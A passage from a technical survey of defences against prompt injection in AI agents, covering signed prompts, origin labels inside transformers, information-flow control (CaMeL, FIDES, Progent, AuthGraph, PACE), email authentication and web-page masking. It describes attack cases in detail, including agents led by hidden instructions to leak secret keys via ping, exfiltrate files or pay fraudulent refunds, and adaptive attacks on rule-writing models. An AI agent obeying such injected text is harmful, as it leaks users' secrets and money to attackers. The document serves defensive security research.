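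Five of the 24 variants rephrase a forbidden request to avoid words the policy bans. To catch them, the system uses a language model to estimate how far each new prompt has drifted from the root prompt. Rajagopalan and Rao call this layer "advisory" in their overview. It is in effect another classifier, and the theorems don't make it more reliable.

*Authenticated Workflows*, a companion paper by the same two authors (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), extends the signatures and policies to every tool call and data source. They again report catching every attack without a false alarm, this time in 174 test cases. These cases repeated 18 variants of 11 attack patterns across different agent frameworks and configurations, so there were far fewer than 174 distinct attacks.

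Their classification of the 11 patterns is more informative. Cryptography alone stops only one of them, session fixation, in which an attacker gets a victim to use a login session the attacker already knows. Stopping the other ten, including prompt injection, depends on policy. In one example, a poisoned document leads the model to request a file of credentials. The request has a valid signature, but the tool refuses it because the policy forbids files with such names. Most of the protection in this system therefore comes from deterministic checks on actions, which would work much the same without signed prompts.

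### A verified label and an obeyed one

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, September 2025) proposes a framework that leaves more to the model. Its contributors include people from Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Cisco. They compare the framework to HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The software computes an integrity hash from a text's origin, content and metadata, and can reject the text if the hash no longer matches. They mention no secret key in describing this hash, and a hash without one does not stop a deliberate attacker. They may intend a keyed hash, though, since they also draw a comparison with HMAC, a common type of message authentication code.

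The framework then wraps user messages and tool outputs in tags and adds written instructions for the model to distrust outside content. The comparison with HTTPS does not hold here, because a browser's code refuses a connection that fails its checks, whereas these instructions work only if the model follows them. In one printed example, they class the user's own messages as untrusted external content, so the model has to decide which untrusted requests to carry out. A2AS also includes permissions that ordinary code enforces, but they don't depend on the tags. Neelou and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that some models may misinterpret the instructions or follow them only partly.

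With signed prompts, the gateway can therefore prove that nobody forged or altered a label, as long as the keys are safe and the code is correct. The model may still ignore the label, so signing gives a much weaker guarantee about how the model behaves.

Models can disregard correct labels because they rely more on a passage's style than on its tags, as Willison reported. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how a model represents the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags, such as those for a user's message and a tool's output, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

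Next they wrapped real user messages in the tag for tool output. In four openly available models, the probe still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and no more than 20% that it came from a tool. If the tag determined how the model represents a text, the probe should have classified these messages as tool output.

In another experiment, an agent had to summarise web pages containing a command to send a secret file to an outsider. Ye and colleagues varied only the text around the command and sorted 1,000 attempts by how strongly the command registered as the user's words. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% of the time in the highest. The agent had received every page as tool output, so a signed label identifying it as tool output would have been correct and its signature valid each time, including when the attack succeeded.

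The probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate sources better. The two models in Peh's test respected their fences, but the attack was simple. Signing the labels would not have prevented the failures Ye and colleagues found, because nobody had forged anything. Misreading metadata that an attacker has forged is a different problem.

### Origin labels inside the network

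*Origin Is All You Need* tries to close this gap by changing the network so that the label acts on it directly. The application gives each token a number, called a ring, based on the channel the text came through, so it does not need to judge the text's content. Ring 0 is for the system prompt, ring 1 for the model's own earlier output, ring 2 for the user's messages and other permitted text, and ring 3 for untrusted outside text.

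A language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The modified model adds a second list that depends only on the ring, so that the same word from two sources looks different from the start. A further change affects attention, the operation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes a score for tokens *i* and *j* from two lists of numbers, *qᵢ* and *kⱼ*, which depend on the tokens' content and context. The modified version adds a term *B* that depends on their rings *rᵢ* and *rⱼ*:

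*aᵢⱼ* = *qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d* + *B*(*rᵢ*, *rⱼ*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists. At the start of the second training stage, *B* is a large negative number when the model's own output or the user's text draws on untrusted text, and zero otherwise. Without this bias, the user's text could pick up the attacker's influence and pass it on. The model turns scores into weights by exponentiation, so a bias of −5, for example, would multiply the weight of an untrusted token relative to the others by *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

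This attention bias provides most of the protection. When the researchers set it to zero in the finished models, the attack success rate on three unfamiliar datasets rose from almost nothing to between 12% and 98%. The models still had access to the labels through the embeddings but mostly failed to act on them.

The researchers also used full access to the model's weights to attack a modified version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They ran two attacks, both of which used gradients to search for text that would make the model follow an injected instruction. For comparison, they attacked the original model and a version with ordinary fine-tuning but no origin labels.

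| Version of Llama 3 | GCG attack | NeuExe attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.71% | 48.44% |
| Fine-tuning only | 3.19% | 19.69% |
| Fine-tuning with origin labels | 1.44% | 1.56% |

(The paper's prose gives a slightly different figure for the last cell, 0.87%.) The labels helped a lot against the NeuExe attack, but fine-tuning alone had already stopped most of the GCG attacks. The results are good for an adaptive test, but the test was fairly narrow. Each attack looked for a single text that would work across many prompts, whereas a real attacker could tailor the text to one target. The researchers also didn't try reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms or human attackers, which accounted for many of the successful attacks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

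Claude Sonnet 5 measured utility by comparing each modified model's answers to 805 general requests with the original model's answers. A score of 50% means the two were equally good. Llama 3 scored 48.8%, the small model SmolLM2 49.5%, Qwen2.5 60.9% and Mistral 42.7%. All but Mistral therefore kept their general abilities. Without an initial round of training on 105,000 ordinary examples, the four models scored only 18% to 29%.

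These requests included no outside documents, so they could not show whether the model can still use untrusted text. It probably can't make much use of it. *Origin Is All You Need* acknowledges that the model suppresses everything in ring 3, including legitimate content. The training data avoided this conflict because the researchers inserted an attack into an ordinary passage and put only the attack in ring 3, leaving the rest of the passage in ring 2. The labels therefore marked exactly which words were malicious, information a real application doesn't have. The finance office's software can tell only that the whole email came from outside. If it puts the email in ring 3, the assistant may be unable to use the amount or the bank details, but putting it in ring 2 removes the protection.

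The design combines authentication with model-level robustness. Code outside the model assigns the label. The researchers use no cryptography, but that code could, for example, put an email in ring 2 only if it has a valid signature from a known colleague. The effect of the label still depends on trained weights, though, and some attacks succeeded. An infinitely negative bias would make the suppression exact, but that would be little different from deleting the email. The researchers suggest more rings for sources of mixed trust, with moderate suppression and a detector for suspicious passages. That would let the assistant read more of its mail, but it would again mean relying on a model to recognise attacks from their content.

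## Tracking where data came from and limiting actions accordingly

The designs described so far give the model a label showing where data came from and rely on the model to respect it. Ordinary code can instead enforce a policy based on these labels. The code labels every piece of data, carries the labels along when the agent copies, summarises or combines data, and checks them against the policy before each tool call. This is origin tracking, which computer scientists usually call information-flow control or taint tracking. A hostile email may still trick the model into attempting a payment, but the code can block it.

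### Biba's rule and the reference monitor

Most of these systems apply a rule that Ken Biba of the MITRE Corporation published in 1977. Every program and piece of data gets an integrity level, a measure of how far it can be trusted. In Narisetty and colleagues' summary, a program that reads data below its own level drops to the data's level, and no program may write to anything above its own level.

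The finance assistant starts at the high integrity level because its context holds only the system prompt and the employee's request. When it reads an email from outside, it drops to the low level. It may then no longer authorise payments, because they are high-integrity actions. Only endorsement by a trusted party can raise the assistant, or a value it has read, to the high level.

In its simplest form, the scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Combining two pieces of data joins their labels, written ⊔, and a single untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted:

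T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, turn this into a check on tool calls. Let ℓ₀ be the label of the decision to make the call, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of its arguments, such as an amount and an account number. A call with serious consequences goes ahead only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

Labels can also be more detailed. An integrity label can list everyone who may have written a piece of data, and combining two pieces merges their lists. A confidentiality label can list everyone who is allowed to read a piece of data, and combining two pieces keeps only the names on both lists. If Alice and Bob can read one file, and Bob and Carol can read another, only Bob can read a summary of the two.

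The reference monitor that enforces such a policy goes back to a 1972 study James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. The monitor has to check every access, withstand tampering and be small enough for people to verify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code that shows why checking nearly every access isn't enough. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to strangers, but it exempted ping, a small network utility. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to leak secret keys through ping.

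Biba's rule makes an ordinary agent much less useful when applied directly. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a language model used for an answer, so once the model has read one outside email, the code has to treat everything it produces as untrusted. Costa and colleagues added label checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o and tested it on AgentDojo. With no attack under way, the share of Slack messaging tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

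### A plan written before the email is opened

In 2023, Willison proposed a way around this that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model makes the plan and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers are stored in named variables, and the privileged model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

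Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, has the privileged model write a complete program before the agent opens anything. From the employee's request to deal with the travel claims, it might write this:

```
emails = search_inbox("travel claim")
for email in emails:
    amount  = quarantined_model("How much is claimed?", email)
    account = quarantined_model("Which account should receive it?", email)
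    pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the emails and gives each one to the quarantined model, which returns an amount and an account number. The interpreter tags both values with what CaMeL calls capabilities, which record where a value came from and who may read it. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the tags against the policy for payments.

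Suppose an email also contains a command to send the payroll file to a stranger. The command has no effect, because no line of the program sends files and the quarantined model can't add one. The sentence claiming the department head's approval has no effect either, because the program doesn't use it. The program does use the amount and the account number, both of which an attacker may have invented. If company policy requires account numbers to come from payroll records and amounts from the approvals database, the interpreter blocks the payment or prompts the employee to endorse the values.

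A better program would start from the approvals database, list the refunds the department head has approved but nobody has paid, and send each one to the account in the payroll records. It would pay the genuine claim and ignore the false one without reading either email. Origin tracking can stop the agent from accepting an email in place of the evidence in that database, but it can't create that evidence.

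*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, distinguishes between the protection provided by the dual LLM design, which covers the control flow (which actions run and in what order), and that provided by the capabilities, which cover the data flow (the values those actions use). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show why a fixed plan alone isn't enough. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, a malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a step, but it can rewrite the message. In the finance office, a fixed plan without a policy on account numbers would still pay the attacker.

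Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. How much utility it loses depends heavily on the model and the tasks. When Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, reran CaMeL with the older GPT-4o, it completed 53% of the tasks and the undefended agent completed 79%. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but a weaker model probably does find it harder to write a whole program in advance.

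### Deciding one step at a time

A program written in advance suits tasks with predictable steps. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES for agents that use the result of each step to choose the next. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with that of the planner's context. It passes trusted data straight to the planner but stores untrusted data in a variable. The planner receives only the variable's name, so its context stays trusted. The planner can have a quarantined model process the variable. It can also open the variable itself, but that makes its context untrusted and rules out many later actions.

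The policy can apply different rules to different arguments. For example, it may require that the decision to send a message and the recipient's address come from trusted data, but let the message text draw on a web page.

FIDES also limits what the quarantined model can pass back. The planner may ask for a yes or no, or for one item from a fixed list, and code enforces that format. The label records both that the answer is untrusted and how much information it can hold. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no in a consequential decision, because a single bit is unlikely to deliver an injection. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, object that one bit can be enough to steer a planner onto the path the attacker wants. The refund case supports them. Asking the quarantined model "Does this email ask for a refund?"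 is harmless, but if the planner asks "Has the department head approved this?", a false yes is enough for the fraud to succeed.

In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent with no policy checks. Without checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and then acting on its contents. With checks, none succeeded, after Costa and colleagues excluded three cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. They used one fixed attack. The table shows how many tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

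| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables recovered much of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policy already allowed most of the tools to run on untrusted data. Some of the remaining losses came from GPT-4o mixing up its variables, and the travel score rose to 68% with OpenAI's o1. Other losses were deliberate, because many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

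### Rules about the action alone

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, without using origin labels. In the finance office, one rule might allow payments of up to €500 to accounts on the staff list. By default, Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way.

Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. After a tool returns a result, the model can propose new rules. That step is risky, because the result may contain an injection that argues for more permissions. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that can decide whether one logical condition implies another. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P*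 allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other proposal is an expansion and needs approval, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the updates were expansions.

Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on utility, even though Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion of the rules automatically to imitate a careless user. When the rules were written from the request alone and never updated, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the rules. Adding Progent to the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist manipulation, lowered its attack success rate from 4.8% to 0.3%.

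Progent doesn't track origin, so it can't check whether the agent took an account number from the payroll records or from an email. This matters little if the rule names the one correct account, but if the rule allows any staff account, a dishonest colleague can claim for a trip that never happened. Shi and colleagues place attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs outside Progent's scope. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and that a malicious tool result may lead the update mechanism to relax those rules.

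### An adaptive attack on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at that update mechanism. Their injection presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the model writing the rules would add a permission for it. Shi and colleagues had already tried similar attacks with GPT-4o and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues re-tested Progent to see whether it would still resist such attacks when a much weaker model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, both ran the agent and wrote the rules.

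The test used the first eight user tasks from each of three of AgentDojo's four applications, along with every injection the benchmark provides for them. Narisetty and colleagues ran the whole study three times and averaged the results.

| | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, attack success | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack, attack success | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
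| Office work, attack success | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Excluding the office tasks, where the small model ignored the injections even without a defence, Progent cut the attack success rate from about 39% to about 6%. However, it required roughly 15 times as many model calls per task and caused a large drop in utility that Shi and colleagues had not seen with GPT-4o. The drop probably occurred because a weak model writes rules that block legitimate steps.

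The result for the adaptive attack is much less informative. It did worse than the standard attack on average, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker who knew both attacks would use whichever worked better in each application and would succeed about 4.8% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues wrote this one template by hand and did not refine it in response to failures, whereas the attacks that broke twelve defences in tests by Nasr and colleagues relied almost entirely on such refinement. Narisetty and colleagues also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, though they are frank about these limits. Their test doesn't show that enforcement outside the model withstands a determined opponent. They suggest next trying an attack that uses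 only actions the policy already permits, as the fraudulent refund does.

### Matching each value with an authorised source

One way to address the gap in Progent is to combine the two ideas in a policy that specifies where each argument may come from. AuthGraph, a system by Wang and colleagues, does this. A planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It specifies the expected tool calls and, for each sensitive argument, which tools may supply it. A checker then compares this specification with what the agent does.

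In the AuthGraph paper's example, a user asks for a flight and a hotel, and an attacker has put a flight code in a hotel listing. The agent books that flight. The tool is right and the code is in a valid format, so a rule that checked only tool names and formats would allow the booking. AuthGraph's specification requires flight codes to come from the flight search, and the checker doesn't find this code in the search results. For the refund, the specification could require the account number to come from payroll and the amount from the approvals database. This would enforce the better of the two CaMeL programs without fixing every step in advance.

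With GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, while utility fell only from 79% to 76%. When Wang and colleagues switched off the check on where arguments came from, 18% of attacks succeeded, so tracking origin contributed a good deal. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds, AuthGraph completed 51% of tasks, compared with 53% for an undefended agent, 7% for Progent and none for CaMeL. The Progent and CaMeL results come from Wang and colleagues, who built a competing system, and the attacks came from the benchmarks and weren't adapted to AuthGraph.

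The flexibility makes the checks somewhat less certain. Text matching settles about 60% of the checks that would otherwise need a model, and a model judges the rest. A model also decides whether an unexpected tool call is a harmless extra step. When a task needs a new plan partway through, the planning model reads tool results, though code still limits it to a list of approved tools. If an attacker corrupts the flight search itself, the false code still passes because it comes from the expected source.

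*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks both things just before each call. One check traces whether untrusted or secret data can reach a dangerous action through the recorded steps. The other tests whether the action's concrete effects fall within the authority that code has derived from the user's authenticated request. In 76 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate or tied for it, and it lost at most three percentage points of utility. An adaptive search failed against all 30 of its targets, but with a sample that small, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%.

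Li and colleagues then switched parts of the system on and off across 1,167 matched cases. The check on authority provided most of the security, and tracing where data had been provided much less. That ranking may depend on the benchmarks, where the injected goal is usually something the user never asked for. Tracing matters more when an attack alters a value inside an authorised action, as in the flight example. The formal guarantees apply to a stricter version of PACE than the one tested. The tested version could release a call that the tracing had blocked if the user's authority covered it.

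### What a perfect check would still miss

Even a flawless reference monitor relies on labels that something else assigned, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the code that carries them as part of the trusted computing base. Narisetty and colleagues found the initial labelling under-specified in every system they surveyed. Nearly all of these systems treat the user's message as trusted, which is wrong whenever the user pastes in text from a website. They add that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if a developer forgot to label it. An attacker may also try to forge the information the labelling code relies on, such as a sender's name.

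The benchmark results avoid this difficulty because Costa and colleagues knew where the attacks were when they labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo injection used it. This tests the enforcement cleanly, but a real deployment has no list of where attacks will appear. In one of their cases, a user asked the agent to change a bank password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious from its large amount, which was labeled trusted, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. This broke no rule, but anyone who can send the user money chooses the amount, so the trusted label would be doubtful outside the benchmark.

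Labels also follow data only along paths that the code tracks. Suppose a program contacts a website only if an employee's salary exceeds some figure. An observer who sees the visit learns something about the salary, though the program never sent it. This is a side channel, a way for information to escape through a system's behaviour. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system, one using an indirect dependency like this one and the other using errors that an attacker could trigger. They also discussed a third, based on timing, which their implementation reduces.

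Costa and colleagues knowingly accept this gap. They prove explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data but still lets an observer infer something about that data from the order of tool calls. Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages. The stronger property, noninterference, would require that secrets make no observable difference, but an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly use a tool with visible effects again. PACE has a related weakness. It searches outgoing data for protected values in several encodings, but it can miss a secret that has been paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

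The monitor also cannot prevent harm when the agent takes no forbidden action. For example, an email could trick the quarantined model into writing a false summary, and the employee could read it and make the payment herself. CaMeL and Progent both exclude such attacks from their goals. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could cause FIDES to produce an empty summary. They suggest requiring trusted data for the text as well, but an assistant under that rule could not summarise outside mail for anyone but the user.

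### Labelling a screen

Labeling data by source is especially hard when the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A screenshot mixes the operator's buttons with strangers' posts, and a click at a given position may save a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is there.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) keep the planner from seeing the screen. The planner writes a branching program in advance, with instructions for every situation it can foresee. While the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agent kept up to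 57% of the performance of leading models.

An attacker can't add a branch, but false content on the screen can lead the quarantined model to report something untrue. The interpreter then follows a branch meant for another situation, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They left out CaMeL's data policies because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to, and they conclude that any data-flow protection for computer use will be probabilistic.

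Seip and colleagues disagree, and their system, SA-CUA, shows part of the screen to the planner. Their code reads the accessibility tree, the description of on-screen elements that an operating system provides for screen readers. Everything starts out masked, and fixed rules uncover the parts that only the site's operator can change. A model proposes the rules in advance, based on the page's structure with the text removed. On 160 screens that the researchers labelled by hand, the rules exposed no free text from untrusted sources. They also hid between 62% and 77% of the trusted elements, depending on the model that wrote them.

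When the task needs an untrusted value, SA-CUA tries to endorse it without asking the user. A component that has not seen the value works out what it should be from trusted sources, and code compares the two. In the finance office, an account number from an email would pass only if it matched the payroll records. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but can't get a value of their choosing accepted unless the trusted source is also wrong.

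On 65 tasks with injections, using a Qwen model as planner, SA-CUA completed 86.2% and no attack succeeded. The design by Foerster and colleagues also stopped every attack but completed only 18.5%. An undefended agent completed 95.4%, and attacks succeeded on 46.2% of the tasks. On a small set of OSWorld tasks without attacks, SA-CUA completed 30.6% and the undefended agent 58.3%. SA-CUA protects only integrity, so the agent might still reveal a secret in a public post. Seip and colleagues also treat GitHub as a reliable reference because some tasks would otherwise be impossible, even though strangers can publish there.

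They also ran ten of the harder attacks against two of Anthropic's models, with the company's default safeguards and no origin tracking. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, so in this very small sample training protected the model without making it less useful. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both emails from an address made to look like a colleague's, and sent the impersonator a sales report. SA-CUA checks recipients against a contact book, and the false address would not have matched.

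## Verifying senders, websites and tools

An origin-tracking system depends on its first labels, so something has to decide whether an email, a web page or a tool counts as trusted. Existing software already authenticates much of this traffic. Browsers check which server they have reached, mail servers check which domain sent a message, and some software checks who published a tool. A developer can pass the results to the code that assigns labels. But each check identifies something much larger than the sentence the agent is about to act on, such as a whole server or company.

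### HTTPS and the server

When an agent opens an HTTPS connection, the server presents a certificate for its domain name and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides then agree on temporary keys, which encrypt the traffic and reveal any change made to it in transit. This confirms that the page came unaltered from a server entitled to use that name, but not that the domain's owner is honest. A fraudster can get a valid certificate for a domain they have registered.

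The finance assistant probably fetches its mail over a connection like this. The check shows that the refund email came from the company's mail provider. But the provider delivers mail from colleagues and strangers over the same connection, so the check doesn't show who wrote the email.

The proof also lasts only as long as the connection. Both ends hold the temporary keys, so either could have produced any record of the conversation, and a page saved in the agent's memory has no signature to check later. The agent's code therefore has to record the page's origin when it downloads the page.

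### Email and the sending domain

Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending organisation's mail server signs an email's body and selected header lines with a private key. The receiver checks the signature with a public key, which it looks up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. A second method, the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), lets an organisation publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.

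Neither method checks the address the reader sees. A fraudster can sign an email for a domain of their own and put the company's address in the "From" line. A third standard, DMARC, closes this gap, and Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out its current version. Let *a* be the domain in the "From" line, *d* the domain that DKIM has verified and *s* the domain that SPF has verified. Writing ~ for "is aligned with", a message passes if

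(DKIM passes and *d* ~ *a*) or (SPF passes and *s* ~ *a*)

Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment requires only that they belong to the same organisation, so a signature from mail.company.example would match an address at company.example. The domain owner also publishes how it would prefer receivers to handle messages that fail, such as by quarantining or rejecting them, but receivers don't have to follow that preference.

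If the refund email passes DMARC, that rules out an outsider who typed the company's address into the "From" line. But DMARC authenticates only domains, so a pass doesn't show that the named colleague wrote the email. The company's mail server has to stop employees from sending under each other's names, and an intruder with the colleague's password would also pass. Herr and Levine state that a pass carries no "explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message.

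A DKIM signature normally covers the whole body of an email, including any false statements in it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's most successful attacks quoted a permission the user had never given. A valid signature on such an email would show only that the text, including the invented quotation, had left the sender's domain in that form. The agent would still need separate evidence of the department head's approval.

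DMARC also doesn't check the display name, the human-readable name beside the address. Nor does it detect lookalike domains, so the owner of one can sign for it and pass. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, cites an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which an attacker took over an agent by changing a display name and contacting the agent through a different channel. Code should therefore compare the full authenticated address with a contact list, as Seip and colleagues' system does, and never let the model identify people by their display names.

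A failed check does not prove fraud, because legitimate messages sometimes fail, for example after a mailing list has altered them. An agent can reasonably treat the sender of a message that fails as unverified.

### Strangers' text on a verified page

Suppose the finance office also has an internal expenses site. Each claim has a page with a status field, which only the approvals software can change, and a notes box, which the claimant fills in. "Approved by the department head" is good evidence in the status field, but in the notes box it is only the claimant's word. The HTTPS check gives the same result for both because one certificate covers them. Online shops with customer reviews and news sites with comments have the same problem.

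*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that separates trusted from untrusted content within a page. A browser represents a page as a Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of elements such as headings, buttons and comments. The site's owner marks every element whose content they cannot vouch for. Software replaces these elements with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page, so the agent still sees the layout and can use the site's own buttons.

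If the agent needs information from a masked element, it asks a quarantined model a question and specifies the type of answer. Code accepts only a yes or no, a number, a date or one item from a list of at most ten. FIDES has a similar design, and SA-CUA also hides parts of a screen, but in this design the website itself can supply the labels.

The method assumes that the site's owner is honest, labels every untrusted element correctly and prevents attackers from running code in the page. Nikolić and colleagues consider this a modest demand because half of internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations. They also found the labelling quick, with 15 to 30 rules per site covering all the untrusted regions on GitLab (a site for storing and discussing code), Booking.com and Reddit.

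Under these assumptions, an attacker's text never reaches the agent, so no injected instruction can rewrite its plan. However, Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker can make the quarantined model give the agent any answer of the permitted type. In one of their examples, the agent looks for a user's project by asking the quarantined model whether each masked name is the right one. If the model falsely answers yes for the attacker's project, the agent invites the user's colleague to that project. They suggest having the agent ask about all the candidates and treat more than one yes as a sign of tampering. They also suggest policies on actions and user confirmation.

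Masking only slightly reduced the work the agents could do. On ten purpose-built sites with 100 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with masking as without it. The median cost per task rose by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, though about 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to read. On a working copy of GitLab, the agents gave up on four of 41 kinds of task because those four needed free text, such as a contributor's name. The agents could do them when the user was able to approve the text before the agent read it, but this brings back the problem of tired people approving things.

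For the security test, the researchers strengthened an existing set of attacks on GitLab and ran them against Claude Sonnet 4. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent, 8% against one with a defensive prompt and never against one with masking. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled only the element that held the injection, the success rate rose from zero to 6%.

The test used only twelve attack goals, and the nonzero rates were uncertain by 5 to 8 percentage points, so it can't establish whether masking with one wrong label is better than a defensive prompt. It does show that a single wrong label voids the guarantee.

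When the site's owner hasn't supplied labels, a model infers them from the page's structure, and some are likely to be wrong. Code removes the page's text first so that an injection can't influence the labelling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit but missed about 7% of the groups on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. It also hid some trusted content on all three sites. Inferred labels may still reduce attacks a good deal, but the strict guarantee requires the owner to label accurately and update the labels whenever the site changes.

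### Scripts that share a trusted origin

WebMCP, a standard being drafted at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), lets a web page offer tools directly to a visiting agent. The expenses site could offer a tool for submitting a claim, so the agent wouldn't have to find and press the right buttons.

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is roughly the domain name and the connection type. A script running under one origin can't normally read another origin's data. But any script that a site includes in its own page runs under the site's origin, whoever wrote it. Many sites include advertising or analytics scripts from other companies, and an attacker who compromises one of these scripts can register tools for agents just as the site can. In the current draft, the attacker can also replace or remove the site's own tools.

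*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, August 2026) adds a registry that page scripts can't tamper with. When a script registers a tool, the registry gives the script an unforgeable handle, and only a script with that handle can change or remove the tool. In 20 trials of each attack, attempts to overwrite or remove genuine tools always succeeded without the registry and always failed with it.

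The registry then assigns each tool a colour. Green tools have a valid handle and behave as declared, so the agent may use them directly. Yellow tools have a valid handle but are declared to change their surroundings, so a model gives them a light check. Red tools either lack a legitimate origin or have done something undeclared, such as sending data out when they were supposed to be read-only. The system quarantines or blocks them. The design also includes a request for the user's consent, which the researchers have not tested.

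The origin check is meant to have a veto, but it can't stop an attacker whose script is already running in the page. The registry issues a valid handle to every script that registers a tool, including a malicious advertising script. The origin on the label is correct because the script runs under the site's domain. As Lee and colleagues explain, the handle proves continuous possession, not identity. It shows that the script changing a tool holds the handle issued at registration, but nobody checked during registration whether the script represented the site.

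The experiment measured the effect using malicious tools that had valid handles. The attacker hid instructions in either a tool's description or the result it returned, and made 80 attempts for each combination.

| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Labels, with fixed rules that strip out text | 25 | 2 |
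| Labels, with a quarantined model that checks text | 0 | 2 |

Labels alone made almost no difference. They may have done slight harm in attacks through tool descriptions, because they marked the malicious tools as trusted. They also came too early to reflect a tool's results, since the registry assigns a label before the tool has returned anything. The full system completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack through descriptions and 61 without an attack, a difference that could easily be chance.

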